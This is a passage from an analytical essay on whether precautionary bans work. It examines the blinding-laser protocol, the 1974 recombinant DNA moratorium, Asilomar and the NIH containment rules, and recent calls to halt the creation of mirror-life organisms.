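One view is that the ban stopped weapons that were close to production, after the United States had spent an estimated $400 million or more on them. Of the ten programmes that Human Rights Watch exposed that May, at least five had reached the prototype stage and were available for use in certain circumstances. The group later found six more in military laboratories. The Pentagon cancelled the LCMS, and by June 1996 Norinco appeared to have taken its laser off the market. Doswald-Beck knew of no evidence at the time that anyone else was pursuing an antipersonnel laser.

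The other view is that armies gave up something they hardly wanted. The same $400 million supports this view, since it averages only about $20 million a year over the two decades after American firms began developing specific systems, and it produced little. In 1994 Brigadier General Jack Nix of the Army's infantry school complained to a conference on battlefield lasers that, apart from the two Stingrays, which had since been dismantled, "we have not fielded any systems".

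The Pentagon had also cancelled laser weapons long before any treaty required it. It dropped one for tanks and helicopters in 1983, and another for attack helicopters in 1986 after six years of flight tests. Britain had discontinued its naval dazzler by the time the negotiations began.

Blinding lasers had drawbacks as weapons. They need a clear line of sight, and smoke or dust can weaken or scatter the beam. A laser operator may not know whether the enemy has been blinded, has looked away or is pretending, whereas a gunner can usually see whether a shell has hit. Peters adds that the Gulf War had shown the superiority of American guns and long-range guided weapons, which left little for a laser to contribute. She had an interest in calling the weapon useless because she was campaigning for the ban, and the officials who gave it up had an interest in agreeing with her afterwards.

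Some soldiers did want lasers. American military studies of the early 1980s called them "highly effective force multipliers", and the Marine Corps had a formally approved requirement for a laser weapon in 1995. That requirement was for a "laser countermeasure system", so it doesn't contradict Jan Lodal's remark that there were no ascertainable military requirements, which was about blinding as a method of war. The services mostly asked for a way to defeat enemy optics, and the protocol left them free to pursue it. Crootof also points out that blinding lasers were effective but not uniquely so, since a dazzler can often achieve the same military purpose.

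The evidence for low military value is the stronger of the two, but it doesn't refute the claim that the ban worked. A weapon of little military value can still blind many people, especially if a soldier can carry it. Without the negotiations, the Army would probably have gone ahead with the LCMS, and Norinco would have had little reason to stop selling. Other armies would then have wanted their own. The low value does explain why the ban required so little sacrifice from the United States, which gave up the LCMS but kept its rangefinders and target designators, and the right to build dazzlers.

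It is harder to say how much of this was due to the treaty. The Pentagon cancelled the LCMS eight days before the conference adopted the protocol, and years before the protocol bound any country. The prospect of the conference may have influenced that decision more than the text did. The treaty itself may have made the decision harder to reverse and committed China and Russia to the same rule.

### Burning a soldier but not blinding him

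Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force lawyer, thinks the ban gave up something else, a chance to fight with less killing. He argued this in 2015 in Just Security's *Is it Really Better to be Dead than Blind?*, after the US Navy had declared a laser aboard the USS *Ponce* ready for combat. The laser burns through small boats and aircraft. A Navy admiral had said that the Navy would not aim it directly at people, but Dunlap replied that the law didn't require this. The crew may burn enemy sailors to death, as long as they don't use the laser in a way calculated to cause unnecessary suffering, but they may not use a laser designed to blind people.

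Dunlap blames the Red Cross for this oddity. The ICRC had argued that a blinded person is virtually unable to work or live independently, which he finds insulting to the many blind people who do both. He also denies that blindness will always be incurable, citing progress with artificial eyes. In a sequel, Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?*, he argues for regulating the effects of weapons rather than the weapons themselves. He says treaties that ban a particular weapon reflect a technological "snapshot in time" and can push armies towards something worse. One of his examples is from 1991, when American tanks fitted with ploughs buried Iraqi soldiers alive in their trenches. The law allowed that, but would not have allowed the Americans to drive the soldiers out with tear gas.

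Even Crootof, who considers the ban a success, calls the distinction between killing and blinding "morally bizarre", but governments drew a similar one in 1868, when they met in St Petersburg and banned exploding projectiles that weighed less than 400 grams. Heavier shells were no less deadly but remained legal. The governments reasoned that the aim of war is to weaken the enemy's forces, that disabling soldiers is enough for this, and that a weapon goes too far if it uselessly aggravates their suffering or makes their death inevitable. This principle requires weighing an injury against the military advantage it brings, so nobody has to decide whether blindness is better than death. A small exploding bullet stops a soldier no better than an ordinary one but leaves a worse wound. Similarly, a laser that blinds for life takes a soldier out of the war but also leaves him disabled for decades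 after it ends.

When the protocol entered into force in 1998, the ICRC defended it on this ground, as Disarmament Diplomacy's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998) records. The principle also weakens Dunlap's comparison, though he doesn't discuss this. If weapons that make death inevitable are excessive too, then a laser built to incinerate people is a doubtful example of a lawful alternative. One could remove the oddity by restricting lasers that burn people instead of permitting lasers that blind them.

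The reply's weakness is that nobody can reliably measure unnecessary suffering. Robin Coupland, an ICRC surgeon, tried to develop a measure using data on more than 17,000 patients wounded in armed conflicts. His proposed criteria include whether a weapon inevitably causes permanent disability, whether it targets a particular part of the body and whether an ordinary hospital can treat the wound. Blinding lasers do badly on all of them. Peters cites Coupland's work in favour of the ban, but concedes that the older bans on exploding bullets and poison gas weren't based on any such analysis. Governments banned those weapons because they found them horrific, and Dunlap is right that revulsion can be a poor guide.

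His charge about the snapshot in time fits this protocol less well than others. Article 4 counts blindness as permanent only if it can't be corrected. If surgeons learn to repair a burned retina, the injury will no longer meet that definition, and a weapon designed to cause it will arguably fall outside the ban without any amendment to the treaty.

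## How did biologists stop and restart recombinant DNA research?

In July 1974, biologists stopped some recombinant DNA experiments that they were eager to do, whereas armies gave up a laser that few of their generals wanted. The biologists knew of no illness that such experiments had caused, and two of them had developed the method that made the work easy. Within two years, the US government had made safety precautions a condition of funding for such work.

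### Moving a gene into a bacterium

A gene is a stretch of DNA that carries the instructions for one protein. By 1973 biologists could move genes between species that never breed with each other. The National Institutes of Health's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), a draft study of environmental risks by the main American funder of medical research (the NIH), describes the method, which has four steps:

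1. Biologists break open two kinds of cell and extract the DNA. One kind supplies the gene they want. The other supplies a vector, a small piece of DNA that a cell will copy. This is usually a plasmid (a ring of DNA that bacteria carry outside their chromosome) or the DNA of a virus.
2. They cut both samples with an enzyme that leaves matching "sticky" ends.
3. They mix the pieces. The sticky ends pair up, and a second enzyme seals the joints.
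4. They put the joined DNA into a host cell, pick out the cells that carry the gene they want and let those multiply. Every descendant has a copy.

The host was usually the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Stanley Cohen of Stanford University developed the method with Herbert Boyer of San Francisco and others. In *The Manipulation of Genes*, Cohen recalls adding genes from an unrelated bacterium, and then from a toad, to *E. coli*.

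Biologists knew *E. coli* better than any other organism, but it also lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. A laboratory worker might swallow a few cells, especially since some biologists still sucked liquids into pipettes by mouth. If those cells carried genes from a tumour virus, they might cause cancer. Other cells might make a toxin, or pass on resistance to an antibiotic that doctors relied on.

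There were reasons to doubt this. The laboratory strain, K-12, does not usually settle in a healthy gut. The NIH also expected foreign genes to slow a bacterium's growth. It calculated that if a new strain made up 90 per cent of a population but grew 10 per cent more slowly than its natural rival, it would fall to one cell in a million within 207 generations, or just over eight days if a generation takes an hour.

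But K-12 stays alive while it passes through the gut, so it might transfer its plasmid to a hardier bacterium there. A gene for antibiotic resistance could also help the bacterium carrying it survive, and then the calculation would not apply.

### From one postponed experiment to a public letter

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, joined DNA from two viruses. One was SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in newborn laboratory animals, and the other was a virus that infects bacteria. Robert Pollack, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor in New York, heard about the work and worried about what would happen if the tumour genes got into *E. coli*.

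Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma* reports that Berg meant to put them there, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says he had no such plan. Either way, he stopped because he could not be sure that he and his staff were safe.

One man's restraint was enough only while few others could do the experiment. In June 1973, at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire, Boyer described the much easier method. A majority of those present voted to express their concern to the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government on science. In the letter, the conference's chairs, Singer and Söll (1973), warned that biologists might eventually create new kinds of viruses with unpredictable effects. They asked the Academy to set up a study committee but did not ask anyone to stop work.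 *Science* published the letter that September.

The Academy turned to Berg, who met a small group of colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974. They planned an international conference for the following February, then realised that people might do the riskiest experiments before then. Other laboratories had been asking for plasmids, and according to Time's *Doomsday*, some planned the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up.

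The group therefore published a request to wait. On 26 July 1974 Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

- **Type 1** was making new plasmids that could give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, when those strains did not already have it. This included new combinations of resistance to antibiotics used in medicine, unless plasmids with those combinations already existed in nature.
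- **Type 2** was joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

The signatories were more lenient about DNA from animals themselves. Many animal cells contain sequences also found in tumour viruses, so the signatories asked colleagues to weigh such experiments carefully, but didn't ask them to defer the work. Biologists could still put more toad genes into *E. coli*. The National Library of Medicine describes the letter as a call for a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which makes it sound much broader than it was.

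The eleven signatories included Cohen and Boyer, and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA. They admitted that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated" and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place. They also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee on the hazards, and the NIH did so that October.

Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine states that everyone observed the moratorium. The same claim appears in *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of AI. The moratorium was voluntary and had no inspection system, so the claim can only mean that no violation became known.

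### What Asilomar decided

The letter of July 1974 began the moratorium, and the Asilomar conference ended most of it in February 1975, though people often credit the conference with stopping the research.

About 150 people came to the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast. The NIH counted 52 foreign scientists from 15 countries, 16 journalists and 4 lawyers among them. Most of the other 78 or so were presumably American scientists. No delegates attended on behalf of the public.

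Grace points out that the participants probably also lacked the knowledge of virology, bacteriology and the spread of disease needed to judge the danger. The organisers, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), partly admitted this in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They wrote that little was known about how laboratory bacteria survived in the outside world, and that molecular biologists generally did not do that sort of research.

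The organisers kept the agreement within reach by leaving things out. They excluded the genetic engineering of humans and the use of the technique in weapons. (David Baltimore, one of the organisers, took up weapons separately with the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Its general counsel replied in July 1975 that the Biological Weapons Convention already prohibited making recombinant DNA for that purpose.)

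The lawyers included Daniel Singer, whose wife, Maxine Singer, had co-written the 1973 letter and helped to organise the conference. Their session dealt with who might have to pay if an experiment injured someone. Grace lists this risk of legal liability among the factors that seemed to matter. Even a scientist who thought the hazards imaginary would have had a reason to want agreed rules, because a charge of negligence is easier to defend against if you can show that you followed your profession's recommendations.

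The conference settled on the principle that the effectiveness of containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Containment could be physical, such as filters and airlocks, or biological, meaning hosts and vectors too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The report described four levels:

- For minimal risk, ordinary good practice in a medical microbiology laboratory was enough, such as wearing a coat and not eating at the bench.
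- For low risk, workers also had to stop pipetting by mouth, keep outsiders out and use a safety cabinet for anything likely to create a spray.
- For moderate risk, they needed a laboratory with lower air pressure than its surroundings, so that air flowed in and not out. They also had to use weakened hosts and vectors.
- For high risk, they needed airlocks, showers on the way out, treatment of all waste and air, and rigorously tested hosts and vectors.

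Berg and his co-organisers wrote that estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first". They wanted precautions to start strict and change as evidence came in. This let people agree on what to do next without agreeing on how dangerous the work was.

The Asilomar rules relaxed some of the moratorium's restrictions, kept others and added new ones. Biologists could now join animal-virus DNA to plasmids under moderate-risk containment, but they still had to defer experiments with toxin genes. The organisers added DNA from highly dangerous microbes to the deferred list, along with cultures of more than 10 litres if the bacteria could make a harmful product. They also set rules for animal DNA, which the letter had left to each scientist's judgment.

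Experiments with animal viruses, or with unsorted DNA from mammals and birds, could not restart right away because they required weakened bacteria that biologists had not yet finished making. The organisers expected the bacteria to be ready soon.

Grace reports that Watson and Cohen voted against the final document, though both had signed the letter that began the moratorium. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, also voted against it.

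### Taking a chicken gene through the rules

The NIH advisory committee met for the first time immediately after Asilomar and adopted the conference's recommendations as temporary rules. It then spent more than a year writing its own. When it released a draft in the summer of 1975, most critics thought the rules were too lax, though others thought them too strict. The committee wrote a new draft by voting item by item on three competing versions. In February 1976 the NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, called a public meeting on the new draft.

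The *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules* records two of the objections that went beyond the choice of filters. The biologist Robert Sinsheimer argued that some organisms were bound to escape and that nobody could then stop them, whereas a government can stop the production of a pesticide such as DDT. The philosopher Daniel Callahan argued that scientists had a duty to do no harm but no duty to do this research, so under uncertainty they should lean towards caution. Fredrickson did not accept that these arguments meant stopping the research. On 23 June 1976 he released guidelines that let most of it continue, though the agency's announcement (National Institutes of Health, 1976) described them as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations.

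The guidelines graded laboratories from P1, which required ordinary good practice, to P4, the sealed type used for the deadliest microbes. They also graded hosts and vectors from EK1, the standard K-12 strain with an ordinary vector, to EK3. EK2 meant a system so weakened that only about one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 meant an EK2 system whose weakness had been confirmed by tests in animals.

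A biologist who wanted to study a chicken gene in 1976 would have had to follow the rules set out in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines for Recombinant DNA research* (Singer, 1977).

She would first check the list of forbidden experiments. It covered dangerous microbes, potent toxins, certain new forms of drug resistance and the release of any altered organism into the environment, but not work with an ordinary chicken gene.

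She would then have to decide how to obtain the gene. The simplest way was a "shotgun" experiment, in which she cut up all the chicken's DNA, put the mixed fragments into bacteria and searched for the right one. This was also the riskiest way, because some of the other fragments might carry a hidden virus or an unknown harmful gene. The required precautions depended on where the DNA came from:

| Source of the mixed DNA | Laboratory | Host and vector |
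|---|---|---|
| Primates | P3, or P4 | EK3 with P3, or EK2 with P4 |
| Other mammals and birds | P3 | EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 | EK2 |
| Harmless plants and simple organisms such as yeast | P2 | EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that swap genes with *E. coli* in nature | P1 | EK1 |

Because chickens are birds, the researcher needs a P3 laboratory and a certified EK2 system. The laboratory must have controlled entry and an inward flow of air, and she must handle open vessels inside a safety cabinet. By January 1977, the NIH had certified only three EK2 systems. Two paired a strain called x1776 with different plasmids, and the third used a weakened virus.

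Once she has found the bacteria with her gene and shown that they contain nothing harmful, she may move to P2 and EK1. She could also have started one level lower in either the laboratory or the host, but not both, if she had first purified the gene to 99 per cent and shown that it was harmless.

The two kinds of containment back each other up. If an accident releases 1,000 bacteria and one in 100 million survives, a survivor should appear about once in 100,000 such accidents. But a dense culture of *E. coli* has about a billion cells in each millilitre, so 10 litres contain about 10 trillion. If all of it went down the drain, the same survival rate would leave about 100,000 living cells, which is a good reason to treat large cultures more strictly.

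The ranking in the table was mostly educated guesswork. The committee put primates at the top because their genes, and any viruses in their tissue, seemed most likely to work in humans. No EK3 system existed in January 1977, so anyone who wanted to do a shotgun experiment with monkey DNA needed one of the few P4 laboratories.

### Whom the rules bound

The NIH could enforce its guidelines without a new law because it paid for most of the research. Applicants had to estimate the hazards of their experiments and certify that they had the right facilities. Each institution had to set up a biohazard committee to check the facilities. If scientists broke the guidelines, the NIH would end their grants. Fredrickson sent the guidelines to about 25,000 grantees and contractors.

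The original guidelines bound only research supported by the NIH (Congressional Research Service, 1982). By January 1977, four other federal bodies, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense, had said that they would apply the guidelines to their own grantees. But a drug company using its own money could still legally do an experiment that the NIH had forbidden to every university it funded. Singer expected extensive voluntary compliance from private industry, but she did not think it was enough. She wanted a federal law to extend the rules to all recombinant DNA research in the country and to avoid differing state and local rules.

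Her worry about local rules had a basis in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a special laboratory for the research. The city council held its first hearing on 23 June 1976, the day Fredrickson released the guidelines. At the second hearing, on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" halt to experiments that needed P3 or P4 laboratories, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. It also voted to create a citizens' review board.

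Some opponents of the laboratory were scientists. George Wald, a Harvard biologist and Nobel laureate, pointed out that the building chosen for it was 50 years old and full of ants. According to The Harvard Crimson, he thought the ants could not be eradicated. This was a fair objection, because the plan depended on keeping organisms inside the building.

No one on the review board had done biological research. According to Cambridge Day, its seven members included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company and a physician. Dalton counted eight members in *DNA, Eventually*, a report from the time. They ran their meetings like a jury, with 75 hours of testimony and 25 of deliberation, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. The board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under rules only slightly stricter than the NIH's.

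The board's verdict suggests that the NIH rules could satisfy people with no stake in the research. But it isn't strong evidence that the rules were safe, because Cambridge Day reports that the scientists in favour had the more polished argument, which may have swayed the board.

Mayor Alfred Vellucci, the project's loudest opponent, asked for another 90 days and got 30. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reported that the council wrote the board's main proposals into law on 7 February 1977. Vellucci voted for the ordinance only after his own proposal had failed, and he filed an affidavit to make that clear. The ordinance created a five-member committee to oversee all recombinant DNA work in the city.

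Cambridge passed an ordinance on recombinant DNA research, contrary to the National Library of Medicine's history, which states that none of the federal, state or local controls proposed in the 1970s became law. The ordinance had practical force because it covered institutions in the city whether or not the NIH funded them. McKibben (1980) reported in *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA* that the council revived the review board in November 1980 to study commercial manufacturing.

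Congress never closed the gap for the rest of the country. Members introduced several bills, including one by Senator Edward Kennedy that would have created a national commission to regulate the work. Opponents did not want a separate regulator. Fornell (1977), in a letter about the bills, preferred to leave regulation to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, the NIH's parent department, which he considered more "science-oriented" and more likely to protect commercial secrets. None of the bills passed, and by the end of 1978 the NIH was revising the rules that a law would have extended.

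### Does the pause pass the three tests?

The pause is a clearer case of acting before a disaster than the laser ban. Lasers had already injured people before the ban, some perhaps in war. In 1976 the NIH knew of no case in which recombinant DNA technology had created a hazardous agent. The biologists were acting on a danger nobody had seen, so the case depends heavily on whether their fear was reasonable.

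The restrictions also burdened biologists, some more than others. The moratorium was not legally binding and lasted only seven months, but it covered experiments that biologists were ready to do, in a field where the first to publish gets the credit. Those who wanted to work with toxin genes or primate DNA had to wait longer or find one of the few suitable laboratories. From June 1976, the NIH could enforce its rules by withdrawing funding.

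There is little doubt about what the biologists wanted to prevent. The 1974 signatories named the organisms they were worried about, and the later rules graded experiments by how likely they were to create and release such an organism. The rules were not designed to prevent deliberate misuse. A P3 laboratory keeps bacteria from escaping by accident, but it doesn't stop a scientist from taking them out on purpose.

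## Was the recombinant DNA danger real, and was the pause a success?

The epidemics and infectious cancers that biologists feared in 1974 never came. Within about four years, researchers in the United States and abroad had completed more than 250 recombinant DNA studies and seen no sign of harm to people or the environment.

A clean record of that size is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If each study had a 1.2 per cent chance of causing harm, 250 in a row would pass without incident about one time in twenty. Many of these studies also took place under precautions, so they show little about what would have happened without them. Biologists needed to know whether *E. coli* K-12, the laboratory strain that usually carried the foreign genes, could spread among people, and whether a tumour virus's genes could get out of it and infect an animal.

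### Could the laboratory strain start an epidemic?

Specialists discussed the question about K-12 at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* devoted an issue to the subject, *Risk Assessment of Recombinant DNA Experimentation with E. Coli K12*. To start an epidemic, K-12 would have had to settle in the gut, make its host ill and pass to other people. A bacterium needs many genes working together to do that, and biologists were adding only a few.

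By about 1978, experts in infectious disease and epidemiology agreed almost unanimously that K-12 could not settle in a normal human or animal gut, and that a piece of foreign DNA would not make it cause disease. Experiments supported part of this. Where biologists had tested survival, altered bacteria lost out to their unaltered relatives unless conditions favoured the added gene.

This dealt with the worst fear but left smaller ones. A technician who swallowed toxin-producing bacteria might fall ill without infecting anyone else, and a hardier strain might still pick up the plasmid. Susan Wright, a historian of science, covers Falmouth under the heading "The Politics of Risk Assessment" in *Molecular Politics*, as part of a study of how scientists end technical controversies.

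### The polyoma experiments

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, virologists at the NIH, and their colleagues tested the fear about tumour viruses directly. They planned to put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into bacteria, give the bacteria to animals and see whether the animals became infected. The test was sensitive because any viral DNA that still worked when it reached a mouse's cells could multiply there.

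The team also measured how infectious the DNA was without the virus's protein shell. In *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979) found that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the whole virus at infecting mice, though a ten-thousandth to a thousandth of a microgram was still typically enough to infect them. Animals that ate microgram quantities, roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times as much, did not become infected. This was reassuring because biologists had worried about people swallowing the bacteria.

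In March 1979 the team published its work on viral DNA carried by *E. coli* in *Science*, and reported low infectivity there too.

The environmental scientist Donella Meadows gave a more critical account of the test in a column for Grist, based on a transcript that Wright had found in an MIT archive. When NIH virologists planned the test in 1976, they discussed using bacteria known to cause disease, which would have shown the worst case, but they chose weakened bacteria. One of them said that using the disease-causing bacteria would take them "politically in the wrong direction even though scientifically it does make more sense".

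The transcript is damaging because a test with weakened bacteria can't show what would happen if the viral DNA reached a hardier strain. It can still show that the NIH's precautions worked, since the rules required weakened bacteria for risky DNA. Meadows is less convincing when she claims that the results, which she says included infected animals, never appeared in a major journal. *Science* is a major journal, and low infectivity is compatible with a few infected mice.

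### How the rules loosened

European biologists thought the NIH was wrong about which experiments were more dangerous. The European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO) set up a committee, which arranged its own polyoma test. The biologist Ken Murray ran it under strict containment at Porton Down, a British government laboratory. In a history on EMBO's website, its former executive director John Tooze recalls the committee's argument. Virus particles have evolved to infect cells, so working with a tube full of them is the most dangerous way to study the virus, and working with a copy of its DNA inside *E. coli* is the safest. On this view, the 1974 letter had asked biologists to postpone the safest experiment they could do with a tumour virus.

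Tooze told the NIH in December 1977 that its rules for viruses were nonsense. To his surprise, the NIH proposed a joint workshop, which met at Ascot in England on 31 March 1978. He credits the workshop with persuading the NIH to stop demanding Level 3 (P3) containment. The NIH heavily revised its guidelines in December 1978 and then changed them about every three months. By the early 1980s it had removed nearly all the controls.

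The major revision came before the polyoma papers appeared in *Science*, though officials may well have known the results. The argument from Ascot and the judgement about K-12 were probably major reasons for the revision, and so was self-interest. Tooze says that many people in EMBO's committee wanted to do the experiments, and that the Americans came to Ascot "anxious to use this as a way of dismantling where they'd got themselves". Companies also had growing commercial hopes for the technique. This means that few of the people judging the evidence would have been happy to find a danger. That doesn't make the argument about viruses wrong, and the measurements in mice support it.

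### Was it reasonable to stop in 1974?

Many of those involved came to regret the alarm. By about 1978, signatories of the 1974 letter were drafting a statement that called their earlier fears "exaggerated and unwarranted", though they were arguing against a proposed law and so had a reason to put it strongly. Cohen and Boyer, who had developed the method, both later criticised the process, according to Grace. James Watson had turned against it by the time of the conference. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025) describes him heckling that nobody could even measure the risks.

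Watson meant that biologists should go ahead with their experiments. But if there was no way to measure the risks, nobody could show that they were small either.

A fear can be reasonable and still turn out to be wrong. As Grace points out, people could urge caution without thinking a disaster was likely. Suppose they had thought the deferred experiments had a one in a thousand chance of releasing a disease that killed 100,000 people. That is an average of 100 deaths, which is a lot compared with a seven-month delay. These numbers are invented, but nobody in 1974 could have defended better ones.

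Biologists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have been less worried. Some of the reassuring arguments needed no new data. Scientists already knew that mutant organisms tended to be weak, and one of them, Bernard Davis, reasoned from natural selection that recombinant bacteria would be too. The argument about virus particles was also available, at least in principle. But nobody yet knew how often DNA moves between species in nature, and learning this later made the new combinations look less strange.

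The cost of stopping varied with the experiment:

- Work that Asilomar released outright lost about seven months.
- Joining animal-virus DNA to plasmids had to wait for weakened bacteria. The NIH had certified three such systems by January 1977, so the delay from July 1974 was up to about 30 months, or longer for anyone without a suitable laboratory.
- Experiments with unsorted DNA from mammals and birds, which the 1974 letter had not asked anyone to defer, lost up to about 23 months after Asilomar.

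Most of these are upper estimates, because few laboratories would have started on the first possible day. The field kept advancing despite the delays. By about 1978 biologists had isolated or synthesised the genes for the hormones insulin, growth hormone and somatostatin.

The seven-month pause therefore looks like a reasonable trade for time to think. The later rules on viral DNA are harder to defend, since they kept biologists from using what was probably the safer way to study a virus. The two sides did not discuss this properly until 1978.

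It is unclear whether the precautions would have worked against a real danger. The weakened bacteria turned out to be hardier than their makers believed. Grace imagines a laboratory from which organisms escape about once a month, and rules that halve the chance of an outbreak. The rules would halve the harm from an organism that causes stomach aches, but if the organism could destroy civilisation, they would only delay the disaster by about a month.

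The Asilomar rules had one benefit whether or not the danger was real. The new field had attracted scientists with no training in handling microbes, and their habits shocked more experienced colleagues. The rules forced them to learn some laboratory safety. Berg also thinks the scientists' openness earned them public trust that they would have lost if somebody else had raised the alarm.

### What the biologists left out

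Scientists who regret the pause think it went too far, but other critics think the exercise was too narrow. Luis Campos, a historian, helped to organise a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar. He told the audience that some people remember the 1975 meeting as a model of responsibility, some as a needless disruption of science, and others as an elitist event that shut people out, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*.

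Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, complained that the conference assessed only the experiments its participants wanted to do. That left out commercial uses and deliberate misuse. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told Grace that they spent little time on dangers more than five years away because they were busy with what was already possible.

Two facts that emerged later make the omissions look worse. The Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, and Cobb writes that members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. A few weeks before the conference, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had secretly moved to patent a key technique. Cobb thinks that if this had come out at the time, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich.

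The patent is the critics' stronger point because it gave institutions represented at the meeting a financial interest in the outcome. A debate about weapons would probably not have stopped a government that was developing them in secret despite having signed a treaty against them.

Critics also say, with good evidence, that the scientists acted to keep regulators out. Alex Capron, who attended, recalls in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that the lawyers warned the researchers to take the lead on safety, or others who knew less and cared less about the scientists' enthusiasm would step in. Cobb likewise says that participants chose reform because they feared harsher federal rules.

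A rule can be good even if people adopt it to avoid a worse one. The NIH later issued stricter guidelines than Asilomar had recommended, and the citizens on the Cambridge review board asked for only slightly more. But both were working on a question that scientists had already framed as one of containment. The Making Science Public blog post *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) argues that the public served mainly as an audience and had no say in what responsibility should mean.

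Defenders reply that the narrow agenda is why the conference achieved anything. Cobb, who also criticizes the conference, notes that it had "one limited aim, which could be attained by a vote". Biologists who disagreed about eugenics or patents could still agree on when experiments required lab coats or airlocks. By contrast, Grace reports that scientists tried a similar process for stem-cell research, and that it apparently failed because the disputes there weren't scientific.

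### The anniversary meeting of 2025

The organisers of the anniversary meeting did nearly everything the critics had asked for. In February 2025, 300 people from six continents met for four days at Asilomar. They included social scientists, artists, activists and members of Indigenous groups, and about a fifth were younger researchers. They discussed biological weapons, artificial intelligence, synthetic cells, the release of engineered organisms and the public's role in these areas.

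The participants wrote 27 separate documents, which the organisers called "entreaties", rather than an agreed set of rules. They published each one that won the support of 10 per cent of those attending, or about 30 people. Cobb reports that there was no debate on genetically engineering human beings, and little on experiments that make viruses more dangerous, though the organisers had specifically raised that subject.

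This fits the defenders' argument but doesn't test it cleanly, because the organisers in 2025 weren't trying to end a moratorium and nobody had an experiment waiting on the result. Michael Imperiale, a biologist at the University of Michigan, adds that very few people did this kind of work in 1975, whereas today's tools are cheap and widespread. So a narrow meeting of experts might also fail now.

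The blog post draws too sharp a contrast with 1975 when it concludes that the entreaties leave a regulator nothing to adopt. In 1975 scientists made a promise about their own conduct, which the NIH could turn into a rule, whereas the entreaties ask other people to act and bind nobody. But one subject of the entreaties was mirror life, and within eighteen months the US government had banned federal funding for creating it.

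### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Life uses almost entirely one form of each. Its proteins are made of "left-handed" building blocks, and its DNA contains "right-handed" sugars. Chemists can already make many of the opposite versions. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of these opposite versions, but nobody has built one.

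On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, called for a halt to efforts to create mirror organisms, as HuffPost Greece's *«Mirror Life»* reports. They published the appeal in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. Several of them had previously considered creating a mirror organism a long-term goal of their own research, much as Berg had planned experiments with a tumour virus.

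The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains that immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might barely respond to a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not attack it, and most antibiotics would probably have little effect. It could infect people, animals and plants.

There are doubts about the danger, as there were in 1974. A mirror bacterium would find fewer usable nutrients. British scientific advisers have also pointed out that its reversed molecules might make it worse at infecting cells, according to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report.

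The scientists want to prevent the creation of a self-replicating mirror organism but want work on mirror molecules to continue. These molecules resist the body's enzymes, so they last longer as drugs. More than 20 approved medicines already contain at least one "right-handed" amino acid.

Support for a halt is broad. The synthetic biologist John Glass said pretty much everyone agrees that *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, the quote Ireland (2026) uses as his title. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called the risks "extraordinarily high" and recommended a global forum to develop rules. UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a worldwide moratorium.

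The strongest measure so far is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, which prohibits federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous in specified ways. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms to the list. Researchers who fail to recognise and report forbidden work may lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Agencies have 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue detailed guidance.

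Like the NIH's 1976 rules, the policy is enforced through federal funding, so it doesn't bind laboratories that take none. The government only strongly encourages those laboratories to follow it and warns that refusal may affect future funding. It acknowledges that stopping all such research in the United States would take legislation. As of October 2026, there is no binding global ban either.

It is also easier to give up something that nobody can do yet. In 1974 biologists put off experiments that were ready to start. The 2024 group thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would need heavy investment, so supporters of the halt are giving up little for now. That could change. Earlier in 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled a synthetic cell from non-living chemicals that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. Although it wasn't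 a mirror cell, making it took skills that someone building one would need.

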